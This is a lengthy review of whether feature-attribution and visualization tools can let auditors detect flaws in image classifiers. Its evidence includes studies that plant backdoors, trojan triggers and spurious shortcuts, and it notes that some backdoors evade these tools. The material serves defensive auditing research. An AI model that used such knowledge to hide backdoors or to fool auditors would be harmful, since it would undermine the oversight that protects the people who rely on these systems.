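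The calculation uses simple functions of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. It compares the sign of the attribution at x = 1 with the sign of the gradient there. For the baselines considered, the signs disagree for between 25 and 50 percent of the functions. For example, if n = 2 and a = 1, the gradient at x = 1 is 2 − 1 = 1, so the function is rising. If the baseline's values average 0 and their squares average 0.6, the attribution is f(1) minus the average output, or 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, which has the wrong sign. The 25 to 50 percent rate shows that the failures aren't confined to a few contrived functions, but a polynomial with one input is much simpler than an image classifier.

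The researchers trained ten convolutional networks on each of three public image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The networks reached average accuracies of 99, 90 and 80 percent, respectively. On 20 test images per collection, the researchers measured the effect of each of 10 sampled pixels by varying it by up to 10 percent of its range in either direction and recording the output. They then checked whether the attributions could predict if brightening the pixel would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the pixel. SHAP, Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image) all performed close to random guessing.

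The results were better on five datasets of tabular data, such as credit applications. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than chance on these, although SHAP and Integrated Gradients mostly did not. Bilodeau and colleagues conjecture that the models trained on tables were simpler, which made local slopes a better guide to their behaviour.

The image experiments are good evidence about single pixels in trained networks, but single pixels are an awkward test because one pixel has little influence on the network's output for most images. When Bilodeau and colleagues changed a pixel by less than 1 percent of the range, the computed output did not change at all. They also had to approximate SHAP by blocking out groups of pixels, and their version of LIME added noise to the pixels, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues greyed out whole superpixels. The experiments do not show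 how well region-level explanations would have done.

### Gradients and repeated queries

An auditor can use the gradient to determine whether a small enough change in a feature noticeably moves the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a rule based on the gradient can reach a sensitivity and specificity of 1 on this task. Complete and linear methods can still do no better than guessing, because their scores depend on the model's behavior at a baseline far from the input. In the table above, the gradient correctly separates model B from models A and C.

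It is hard to know how small a change must be for the gradient to predict its effect. Model B has a gradient of 2 at x = 0.7, but the function turns downwards at 0.75. Erasing a hospital tag changes many pixels by a large amount, so the gradient on the tagged X-ray may not predict the result well.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend fixing the question first and then running the model on altered inputs. To find out whether an output depends on one feature, an auditor can try n random values of the feature within a range of width δ and report a dependence if the output ever changes. This never raises a false alarm about a model that truly ignores the feature in that range. If the model's output can change no faster than L times the change in the feature, the probability of catching a model whose output moves by at least ε somewhere in the range is

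1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 percent. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 queries would give a sensitivity above 90 percent. A blind search over all the pixels of an X-ray is therefore infeasible. Without knowing L, the auditor also can't work out how many queries are enough. An auditor who already suspects the tag needs only two queries per image, one with the tag and one without it.

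### Do regions escape the theorem?

Doctors and engineers look for bright areas in heatmaps, and an area might be informative even when its individual pixels aren't. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of features, but for a group of k pixels they assume a class of models that includes functions with 2ᵏ straight pieces. For a patch of 20 by 40 pixels, that would be 2⁸⁰⁰ pieces. The result still largely applies to real networks, because the proof uses only sums of one-pixel functions, which a network can compute with just a few units per pixel.

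The theorem does not apply to Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM's scores don't generally add up to a difference in outputs. Its reliability still has to be established by tests, since being exempt from the theorem is not evidence that the method is reliable.

Some inferences from complete methods also remain valid. A non-zero Integrated Gradients score on the tag's pixels supports the weak claim that the model's output depends on those pixels for at least some inputs. An auditor can't conclude from a near-zero score that the model ignores the tag, as model C shows, or infer the effect of a small edit from the sign of a score. The theorem covers only conclusions drawn from the attributions alone, not the result of a follow-up test such as erasing the tag.

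### What an auditor would need to know about the model

Switching to another method with the same properties probably won't help much. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) gives a formal argument that methods satisfying the usual axioms, such as completeness and linearity, tend to produce similar attributions. Narrowing the set of models that the auditor has to consider possible is more promising.

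Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask when an explanation adds anything to the prediction alone. They start with all the functions the model might be and keep those that give the observed prediction at the point in question. Then they keep only those that would also receive the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if this second step makes the set less complex. They use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well, on average, the best function in the set can match random labels of +1 and −1 on a sample of points, so a set that can match almost any labelling has high complexity.

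By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the auditor knows only that the model is a differentiable function with bounded output, because any such function can be changed in a tiny region around the point to have the required gradient there without changing its values on the sample. Even a function that stays very close to a straight line can have tiny, steep wiggles, and the gradient is then the slope of a wiggle, not of the line. Counterfactual explanations are also uninformative in this setting, and SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unrestricted depth.

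Each method becomes informative once the auditor knows enough about the model. Knowing that the slopes and curvature are low is enough for gradients, and knowing that the trees are shallow is enough for SHAP on decision trees. A developer could also vouch that an explanation holds throughout a region around the point, but somebody would have to check that claim about the model too.

Günther and colleagues work with tabular data and leave images to later research. Their definition of an informative explanation is also stricter than some audits require. A non-zero gradient at a pixel of the tag proves that the output depends on that pixel, which may be enough for an auditor who only claims that such a dependence exists. Their definition counts this gradient as uninformative because it barely constrains the model's behaviour on other images. That standard is the relevant one for an auditor who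 wants to generalize from a few heatmaps to the whole model.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same information. The proof depends on there being equally accurate models that rank the features differently, so it doesn't affect an auditor who makes claims only about version 2.3 of a classifier. But if the company retrains the network on the same X-rays, the hospital tag and the scanner's grain could swap places in the ranking without any change in accuracy.

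### What the strongest activation leaves open

Feature visualization has a similar limitation for a simpler reason. The picture shows the input that activates a unit most, and knowing a function's maximum gives little information about its other values. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos and colleagues turn this into a prediction task. The auditor gets the exact images that produce the unit's highest and lowest activations, along with both values, which is more than a real visualization would provide. The auditor must then predict the unit's activation for a new image.

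Always guessing that a new image's activation is halfway between the highest and lowest values gives an error of at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no method of reading the visualization can guarantee a smaller error for an arbitrary function, for a neural network, or for a network trained in the usual way to minimize its errors. No method can even be guaranteed to identify whether the activation is closer to the highest value or the lowest.

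Knowing that a unit is well behaved helps little in predicting its activation from the inputs that minimize and maximize it. Suppose a unit has one input, x, between 0 and 1, and its activation only rises, from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. The functions x¹⁰ and 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰ both fit this description, but at x = 0.5 the first gives about 0.001 and the second about 0.999.

The same thing happens with a weighted sum of two pixels. Both 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ are lowest when the pixels are black (0, 0) and highest when they are white (1, 1). But for the image (1, 0), the activations are 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. Of the kinds of function Geirhos and colleagues examine, only constants and straight lines in a single input let an auditor reliably predict the activation. An auditor who knows that the activation changes very slowly from image to image can also tell whether an image's activation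 is closer to the minimum or the maximum.

This is another worst-case result, and few people would expect to predict exact activations from a picture. The check that Geirhos and colleagues ran on an unmanipulated network matters more in practice. They used the final layer of Inception V1, where each unit corresponds to one label, so what it should detect is clear. If the visualization of the "cat" unit shows the features the network uses to recognize cats, then feeding that picture back through the network should activate much the same units as real photographs of cats.

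The comparison used rank correlations between activations at each layer, scaled so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs with the same label and 0 is the similarity between photographs with different labels. The visualizations scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and their similarity rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, a synthetic image of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be.

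Geirhos and colleagues accept that the odd colours and textures of synthetic pictures may explain the mismatch in the earliest layers, but the mismatch extends to middle layers that other researchers have described as responding to parts of objects. The experiment covers only the final-layer units of one network and one visualization method, so it doesn't settle whether hidden units would give the same result. A visualization could also pass the check and still be unfaithful. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using these pictures to explore a network and form hypotheses, then confirming those hypotheses with other evidence.

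### When the developer is not cooperating

The mathematical limits described so far apply even when the developer is honest. A developer who controls a model can also make its explanations misleading. Theorists have described cases in which no auditor with realistic computing power could detect a backdoor. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization is not a reliable auditing tool for a third party, such as a regulator, that did not train the model.

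*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how much data an outside auditor would need to detect false explanations by comparing them with the model's decisions. In the paper's setting, the auditor receives a random sample of cases, each with the model's decision and an explanation. An explanation consists of a region around the case and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model within that region. The auditor wants to estimate how often the rules fail to match.

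To check a rule, the auditor needs other cases that fall inside its region. The number of cases required grows roughly as 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population in the smallest region. Regions containing one case in a thousand would be manageable, but in high dimensions the regions can be far smaller. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example where the data lie on three nested spheres in d dimensions and each explanation is a linear rule. At any point on the outer sphere, the rule either disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. For d = 100, the number of pixels in a 10-by-10 greyscale picture, that share is about 6 × 10⁻⁴⁸.

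Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that heatmaps have the same weakness, since a map made for one photograph would hardly predict the model's decisions on any other natural photograph. Their result doesn't cover SHAP, which doesn't fit their definition of a local explanation. It also assumes that the auditor can't choose which images to test, as ordinary black-box access would allow. They conclude that a third-party auditor needs more access to the model, possibly including its parameters or training data.

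## Tests of the tools on models with known flaws

Theorems about arbitrary models do not show how often interpretation tools fail on networks that people train in practice. To measure this, researchers need a network whose behaviour they know in advance. They can erase what a network has learned, or train one with a flaw they chose, and then check whether the tool's output changes accordingly.

### Randomizing the weights

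*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed the least demanding test. Researchers make a heatmap for an image, then replace the network's trained weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output, and make the heatmap again. The randomized network classifies no better than chance. If the heatmap still looks the same, it can't be showing what the network learned in training.

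Some popular methods fail because they are insensitive to the weights of the higher layers. In their 2022 review of this literature, Adebayo and colleagues report this problem in methods that accumulate only positive contributions on the backward pass. Guided backpropagation is one of these methods, since it discards negative gradients at every ReLU. The higher layers combine edges and textures into evidence for a label, so a map that doesn't depend on their weights can show little more than the outlines of the picture.

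The randomization test can make a method look better or worse than it is. A program that used the network's weights only to seed a random number generator would pass, because it would draw a different pattern of speckles for every network, but its maps would explain nothing. Integrated Gradients can seem insensitive to the weights even when the gradients change, because it multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from a baseline. If the baseline is black, and two pixels of brightness 1 and 0.1 have average gradients of 0.2 and 0.4 in the trained network, their scores are 0.2 and 0.04. If randomizing the weights changes the gradients to 0.3 and 0.1, the scores become 0.3 and 0.01. The gradients have swapped order, but the bright pixel dominates both maps, so someone comparing them by eye would see little change.

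Even a fair version of the test has limited use in an audit, because an auditor can recognize a randomized network by its collapsed accuracy, without a heatmap. Auditors worry about accurate networks with hidden flaws.

### Removing the highlighted pixels

Pixel removal tests a heatmap on a working network. The researcher deletes the highest-scoring pixels first, then the next highest, and records the network's probability for its original label at each step. The deletion score is the area under the resulting curve:

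∫₀¹ P(label | image without its top fraction f of pixels) df.

A lower score is better. Suppose the probability starts at 0.9 and drops to 0.1 as soon as a tenth of the pixels are gone. The score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If a worse heatmap delays the drop until half the pixels are gone, the score is 0.50.

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, applied this test to four networks that classify defects on semiconductor wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips. Each image shows which chips on a wafer work and which are defective. One network, ViT-Tiny, is a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and uses learned attention weights to control how much each patch draws on the others. The researchers explained it with Attention Rollout, which multiplies these weights through all the layers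 to estimate how much each patch contributes. They used Grad-CAM for two convolutional networks and Swin-Tiny, a transformer that keeps a spatial grid in its inner layers, as convolutional networks do.

Attention Rollout scored 0.211, against 0.432 to 0.525 for the three networks with Grad-CAM. On one of the convolutional networks, Grad-CAM put nearly the same red blob in the upper left corner of every wafer, whatever the defect. That network's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the nine labels) was still 90 percent, against 80 percent for ViT-Tiny, so high accuracy evidently doesn't guarantee informative heatmaps.

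Two further results count against preferring transformers with Attention Rollout for audits. RISE, a black-box method that hides random parts of the image and averages the masks, weighted by the network's confidence, scored about 0.1 on all four networks, better than every method that used the network's internals. RISE may have had an advantage, because both it and the test black out pixels. When Jia and colleagues blurred the deleted pixels instead of setting them to zero, the ranking of the network families reversed.

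The reversal shows the basic weakness of pixel removal, which is that no deletion is neutral. A photograph with scattered black pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so the probability may fall because the image is unfamiliar rather than because the network has lost its evidence. Zero is a fairly natural replacement value on a wafer map, where it stands for the background, but on a chest X-ray a black patch could look like air. One response is to retrain the network on images without the highlighted pixels, which *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists among earlier tests. Retraining gets the network used to the deletions, but it also produces a different network from the one under audit.

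In *SkipPLUS*, Mehri (2024) found that the original versions of attribution methods based on forward-pass attention performed poorly on vision transformers, mainly because they combined information across layers badly. Jia and colleagues treat faithfulness as a property of the network, the explanation method and the deletion rule taken together, so an auditor who reports a deletion score should state all three. The score still doesn't show whether the heatmap would have exposed a shortcut, because nobody planted one in the network.

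### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data for three tasks: estimating an age group from hand X-rays, grading knee arthritis, and identifying ten breeds of dog. The shortcuts were a text tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. For the hand X-rays, they pasted the tag "MGH" onto the training images of prepubescent children and trained networks on the altered dataset.

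A network's spurious score is the rate at which adding a signal moves its predictions to the associated label. Networks that scored above 0.85 for any of the signals counted as flawed. They were compared with normal networks, which had to score below 0.1.

For heatmaps, the researchers used the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. As a rule of thumb, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They made three kinds of comparison:

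- **Known signal:** the flawed network's maps for images with the signal, against an ideal map that marks only the signal. High values are good.
- **Cause for concern:** the flawed network's maps against a normal network's, for images without the signal. High values are bad, because an auditor who has only such images would see nothing unusual.
- **False alarm:** a normal network's maps against the flawed network's, for images with the signal. High values are bad. A variant compares the normal network's maps with the ideal map.

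The table gives the results for the tag, with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dogs in that order.

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 / 0.51 / 0.71 | 0.66 / 0.49 / 0.76 | 0.67 / 0.47 / 0.79 | 0.81 / 0.76 / 0.88 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 / 0.32 / 0.42 | 0.39 / 0.33 / 0.41 | 0.35 / 0.35 / 0.39 | 0.75 / 0.66 / 0.64 |
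| False alarm | 0.51 / 0.46 / 0.59 | 0.55 / 0.47 / 0.64 | 0.53 / 0.45 / 0.68 | 0.68 / 0.69 / 0.73 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | 0.56 / 0.42 / 0.76 | 0.53 / 0.48 / 0.73 | 0.46 / 0.41 / 0.77 | 0.61 / 0.63 / 0.81 |

The other rows show that guided backpropagation produces far more similar maps for flawed and normal networks than the other methods do, as one would expect from a method that largely ignores the higher layers. This undermines its apparent lead in the top row, where it draws the tag clearly because the tag has sharp edges.

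The other methods also produce false alarms. On the dog photographs, plain gradient maps matched the ideal "tag only" map slightly better for normal networks (0.76) than for flawed ones (0.71). An auditor who saw the tag highlighted in such a map would have learned almost nothing about whether the network used it.

The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown tag, but by their own rule of thumb, values between 0.32 and 0.42 mean that the maps of flawed and normal networks differ considerably. The measure therefore doesn't establish their conclusion by itself. The conclusion is still plausible, because two sound networks trained from different random seeds may also produce different maps, and an auditor with only one network has nothing to compare it with.

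Every heatmap method failed on the blur by every measure. Adebayo and colleagues report that Zhou, Booth and colleagues also found in 2021 that attributions fail on signals people cannot readily see.

TCAV gave fewer false alarms. A radiologist marked finger joints, wrists and forearm bones in a set of hand X-rays, and the researchers compared the networks' sensitivity to these concepts and to the planted signals. TCAV exposed the flawed network when they tested for the tag or the stripe by name, but it performed poorly on the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only the medical concepts, they couldn't statistically distinguish a flawed network from a normal one. A network that relies on a hospital tag may still be sensitive to finger joints, so high scores on sensible concepts don't rule out a flaw.

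Influence functions also depended on prior knowledge. When the test image contained the signal, more of the top-ranked training images contained it too if the network was flawed than if it was not. This held even for the blur, but the auditor has to choose a test image with the signal and then notice what the top-ranked images have in common. The researchers calculated the influences on a simpler linear model that imitated the network. Its outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's, so the rankings describe the network only approximately.

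### The study with 200 participants

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers using explanations. About half had trained a machine learning model. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

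| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Flawed network, not told | Flawed network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants who did not know about the flaw did not conclusively reject the flawed networks with any of the tools. Their median rating fell from 4 to 3 with each tool, and the differences from the control group were statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and influence functions lowered the rating of the normal network just as much. Among participants who knew what to look for, only the TCAV users rejected the flawed network.

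A warning probably helps TCAV users most because the method gives a separate score for each named concept, whereas heatmap users have to judge whether a highlighted tag matters. The study's results are consistent with the measurements. When a signal is visible, the tools can help users confirm that a model relies on it, but they are poor at leading users to suspect it in the first place.

### Explanations may contain more than people can see

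Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the three measures are hard to interpret and can't compare one kind of explanation with another. To show this, they invented an ideal heatmap method, which marks the planted signal exactly when it should, and a useless one that outputs noise. On the cause-for-concern measure, where lower is better, the ideal method scored 0.991 and the useless one 0.996. Their scores on the known-signal measure were also close, at 1.000 and 0.965.

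The researchers instead trained a second classifier to predict whether a single explanation came from a flawed or a normal network. They used this classifier's accuracy as the tool's score, where 0.5 is chance. For each planted signal, they trained 100 flawed and 100 normal networks, then used explanations from 70 of each to train the second classifier and from the other 30 of each to test it.

The images came from two collections of simple computer-drawn shapes, and the planted signals were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole picture. Cardozo and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to make the heatmaps. The second classifier's overall accuracy ranged from 57 to 100 percent. On one collection, it identified the flawed networks from their heatmaps at least 98 percent of the time. It did almost as well on images that neither contained the signal nor belonged to the affected label,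 even though the heatmaps showed no sign that a person would recognize. On the other collection, accuracy for such images was only 59 to 69 percent.

This weakens any claim that explanations contain no trace of an unknown shortcut, but it doesn't give an auditor a usable test. The second classifier had already seen explanations from 70 networks with the same planted signal, so the signal was unknown only in the sense that the image being explained might not contain it. For the company's X-ray classifier, an auditor would have to train dozens of comparable networks with the hospital tag, and would therefore have to suspect the tag already. The traces may also be harder to find in real X-rays than in drawings of cubes and spheres.

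### Twelve normal networks and twenty-four unusual ones

Denain and Steinhardt tested a wider range of flaws with a simpler idea. If a network behaves abnormally, its visualizations should look different from those of normal networks. For reference, they trained 12 copies of ResNet-50, a common 50-layer convolutional network, on ImageNet with identical settings and different random seeds. They compared these with 24 abnormal ResNet-50 networks of seven kinds.

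Ten of the unusual networks had what Denain and Steinhardt call stark anomalies, which usually lower accuracy on ordinary images. Three were trained on noisy images, six on images altered to fool the network (adversarial training), and one on images with changed textures, which made it rely more on shape. The other 14 had subtler anomalies. Six contained backdoors, four were trained on images with the number of the correct label printed in the corner, three were each trained without any images from one of the labels, and one was trained on photographs with blurred faces. Most of these 14 did about as well as the reference networks on ordinary images.

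The researchers measured how different two visualizations look with LPIPS, a distance designed to match human judgements of similarity. If z is the unusual network's visualization for an image and z₁ to zₙ are those of the n reference networks, the anomaly score is

A = [(1/n) Σᵢ d(z, zᵢ)] / [(2/(n(n − 1))) Σ_{i<j} d(zᵢ, zⱼ)],

the average distance from the unusual visualization to the normal ones, divided by the average distance among the normal ones. If the normal maps differ from one another by 0.30 on average and the unusual map differs from them by 0.36, the score is 1.2. A tool "detects" a network if the network's average score over 50 randomly chosen ImageNet images is higher than that of every reference network.

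| Anomaly (number of networks) | Guided backpropagation | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy training images (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Changed textures (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial training (6) | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Backdoor (6) | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Label number in the corner (4) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blurred faces (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
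| Missing label (3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tools did best where an auditor needed them least, since a drop in test accuracy would usually have exposed the stark anomalies anyway. On the subtle ones, no tool was reliable. Integrated Gradients caught every network that relied on the printed number but only 17 percent of the backdoored ones, while caricatures did almost the reverse. No method detected a missing label or the training on blurred faces. (With other versions of the LPIPS distance there were a few exceptions. Guided backpropagation, for example, then caught one of the three networks with a missing label.)

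In a second, easier test, Denain and Steinhardt used 40 ordinary images and 40 on which the unusual network behaved abnormally, for example because they contained the backdoor's trigger. They checked whether the abnormal images received higher anomaly scores, and report the probability that a random abnormal image scores higher than a random ordinary one, which is 0.5 for a useless tool. With 40 images of each kind, they can't distinguish values between 0.4 and 0.6 from chance, and 54 percent of their results fell in that range. Only 31 percent were above 0.7.

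Backdoors were the main exception. All four heatmap methods scored at least 0.94 on every backdoored network, including Integrated Gradients, which had missed five of the six in the detection test. The results differ because the detection test used ordinary photographs without the trigger, and a heatmap can highlight a trigger only if the image contains it. Caricatures had detected all six backdoored networks from ordinary photographs, but in most of the layers tested they were poor at picking out the images with triggers. In the detection test, they may have reflected some other effect of the unusual training, which would have given an auditor very little information about the backdoor.

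Even the good results for heatmaps may depend on the triggers being simple. Denain and Steinhardt mention a 2020 study by Lin, Lee and Celik in which most attribution methods failed to locate more sophisticated triggers.

### Why failing an easy test is informative

Denain and Steinhardt deliberately made both tests easy. Their auditor has twelve sound versions of the same network, whereas a real auditor normally has none. These twelve differ only in their random seeds, so even a small abnormality should stand out. For half of the backdoored networks, they poisoned 30 to 50 percent of the training images, far more than a careful attacker would need. In the second test, the auditor already has the images that cause the abnormal behavior and only has to sort them.

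A tool that fails with all this help is unlikely to succeed without it. Passing shows only that the visualizations differ in some way, and the auditor may still not know what is wrong with the network. The failures therefore matter most when an auditor wants to claim that a flaw is absent. If a network trained without any images of backpacks produces normal-looking visualizations, then such visualizations can't show that a network has no gap of this kind.

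A failure here means only that the average perceptual distance did not stand out. Cardozo and colleagues showed that explanations can contain traces that people cannot see, so a more sensitive comparison might have found the missing labels. There may also have been little to find in ordinary images. Denain and Steinhardt suggest that dropping a label barely changes the network's features, because most features serve many labels.

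### Planted triggers and the competition to find them

Casper, Li and colleagues tested whether tools can help people name a flaw. They planted 12 backdoors, which they call trojans, in one ResNet-50. Four had a small picture as the trigger, such as a smiley face that made the network label an image "bullfrog". Four were triggered by repainting the whole image in a style such as jaguar fur or wood grain. The last four were triggered by ordinary objects, such as a fork that made the network label a photograph "cicada". The small pictures and styles worked on 82 to 100 percent of test images, but the objects worked on only 31 to 43 percent. The network's accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

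The researchers first ran 16 attribution methods on images that already contained a small-picture trigger and measured how well each heatmap matched the trigger's location. Most of the methods did little or no better than an edge detector, a filter that outlines the shapes in an image without using any information about the network.

The researchers then tested nine tools that synthesize or search for images likely to produce a chosen label. Some were versions of feature visualization. Others optimized a patch that would change the network's prediction when pasted into a photograph, sometimes using an image generator to make the patch look more natural. The researchers showed the results to 1,000 people, 100 for each tool and 100 for all the tools combined, and asked them to identify each trigger from eight options.

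Guessing at random among the eight options would give a score of 12.5 percent, and the best single tool got people to 49 percent. If everyone who didn't recognize the trigger guessed at random, a score of 49 percent means that about 42 percent recognized it, since 0.42 + 0.58/8 ≈ 0.49. Combining all nine tools gave the highest score, but not by a statistically significant margin. Visualizing the label's own logit helped more than visualizing the hidden units most strongly associated with it, which suggests that the triggers were spread across several units. No tool succeeded in revealing the style triggers.

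This test was also easier than an audit. The researchers applied each tool to the label the backdoor produced, while an auditor would have to search all 1,000 ImageNet labels. An auditor also has no list of eight possible triggers that is sure to include the right one.

A competition that ended in March 2024 offered entrants $4,000 and authorship for beating the earlier record, according to the organizers' page, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that Yun's team set a new record with an improved patch generator. Entrants could also try to name four further triggers, all ordinary objects that the organizers had kept secret, this time without a list of candidates. Entrants knew which label each trigger produced and could use any method.

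Yun's team and Angus Nicolson identified all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two other teams found three, and an entrant using one of the 2023 tools found only the spoon. Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, is based on TCAV and creates a concept vector from a word. It represents the word with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, then uses a learned mapping to convert that representation into the activation space of the network under study. An auditor can therefore test thousands of concepts without collecting example images.

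This is the best result in any of these tests, because the entrants named flaws that nobody had described to them. But both successful methods compared the backdoored network with a clean one. TextCAVs ranked the concepts that the backdoored network was sensitive to and the clean network was not, and Yun's team looked for differences between the two networks' predictions. A clean ImageNet network is easy to download, but a hospital buying a pneumonia classifier would rarely have a clean version of the same product. It might be able to compare products from different companies instead.

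Style triggers remained hard to identify in the competition, and heatmaps and TCAV failed on blurred backgrounds. These results suggest that interpretation tools tend to miss features spread across a whole image, such as the scanner's grain in the company's X-rays.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

A planted flaw gives the researcher a correct answer to check the tool's output against, but it may be easier to find than flaws that arise by accident. Casper and colleagues point out that planting a trigger tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the label. Natural shortcuts can be weaker and mixed with legitimate evidence.

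The X-ray network with the formula L + 3T has a spurious score of 0.33 if a third of the untagged X-rays it calls healthy are mild enough cases for a tag to change the label. Adebayo and colleagues tested networks that scored above 0.85 or below 0.1, so their results don't directly cover this network. Its reliance on the tag would probably be harder to spot.

Planted flaws can also be harder to find than naturally occurring ones. No one would think to test whether a network labels photographs containing forks as cicadas, but an experienced radiologist might well suspect that a network relies on a hospital tag. In the study with 200 participants, the TCAV users were able to reject the flawed network because they had a warning of this kind.

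The experiments also used older networks. Adebayo and colleagues, Denain and Steinhardt, and the 2023 benchmark all used convolutional networks, and none tested vision transformers or sparse autoencoders. The 2026 wafer study covers transformers but has no planted flaws. Newer tools might do better, as TextCAVs did, but an auditor who relies on one would want to see it tested on the type of network being audited.

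Sampling would remain a problem even with more tests. The researchers chose the 12 triggers and the 24 unusual networks themselves rather than drawing them at random from the flaws in deployed classifiers. An auditor therefore can't use a detection rate of 17 percent or 49 percent to estimate how likely a tool is to find whatever flaw a particular product has.

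## Experiments on whether people can use the explanations

An auditor can misread an explanation that contains clear evidence of a flaw. Suppose a heatmap of a tagged X-ray faithfully highlights both the left lung and the metal tag in the corner. One radiologist may take the bright corner for a software glitch. Another may notice the tag but assume the network relies mainly on the lung. Both would approve the network, and a more faithful heatmap wouldn't help, because this one was already correct.

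Researchers usually test whether people can use explanations by asking them to predict what a network or unit will do on a new image, to find faults the researchers already know about, or to make a real decision, such as a diagnosis, with an explanation in view. Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at another. *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (Nicolson, 2024) therefore proposes measuring how useful an interpretation method is for a specific purpose and type of user.

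### Guessing which image activates a unit

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, recruited more than 1,900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. On each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that strongly activate a unit and nine from the opposite end of its activation range. Between the sets were two new photographs, one from each end of the range, and the participant had to pick the strongly activating one. Guessing would be right half the time. In one version, the reference images were ImageNet photographs, and in the other they were synthetic images made by feature visualization.

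The participants completed 133,310 trials on 767 randomly chosen units from nine image classifiers. The researchers kept 76,000 trials after excluding people who failed simple check questions, answered implausibly fast or took part more than once.

With photographs as references, people chose correctly about 80 percent of the time. If they either understood a unit or guessed, this would mean that they understood it on 60 percent of the trials, because 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8. They did worse with synthetic images on every network that the researchers tested both ways. (The two vision transformers had only the photograph version, because researchers have no generally accepted way to make feature visualizations for them.)

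In theory, synthetic images have an advantage because they should show only what activates a unit, whereas the top photographs for a unit that responds to feathers will also contain beaks, claws and sky. The photographs may have done better partly because the two test images were also photographs, which made matching easier. But an auditor also wants to know how a unit responds to real images, so the comparison is reasonable.

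Larger and newer networks were no easier to read. The nine networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights and were trained on between about a million and 400 million images. None had more readable units than GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1), the oldest of them. The most modern designs scored slightly lower, although most differences between networks were not statistically significant.

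### What happens with less extreme images

The 80 percent figure comes from the easiest version of the task, in which both test images were at the extremes of the unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task on two networks with the same reference images but less extreme test images, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Scores fell sharply when the reference images were photographs and almost to chance when they were synthetic. The 99th percentile is still a strong response, since only 10,000 images in a collection of a million would activate the unit more.

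The test would be unfair if strong and moderate activations came from different features. The researchers checked the distribution of activations and found one smooth peak, with no separate cluster among the strongest activations. This doesn't prove that a single feature causes all the activations, but if several features do, an auditor has even more reason not to describe a unit by its top images alone.

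Suppose a unit in the X-ray network has an activation of 10 when a lung contains a large white patch and 3 when the image contains the hospital tag, and the network adds this activation directly to the pneumonia logit. The unit's top nine images would all show white patches, so an auditor would call it a patch detector. But the tag would still add 3 to the logit, as much as it does in the company's network.

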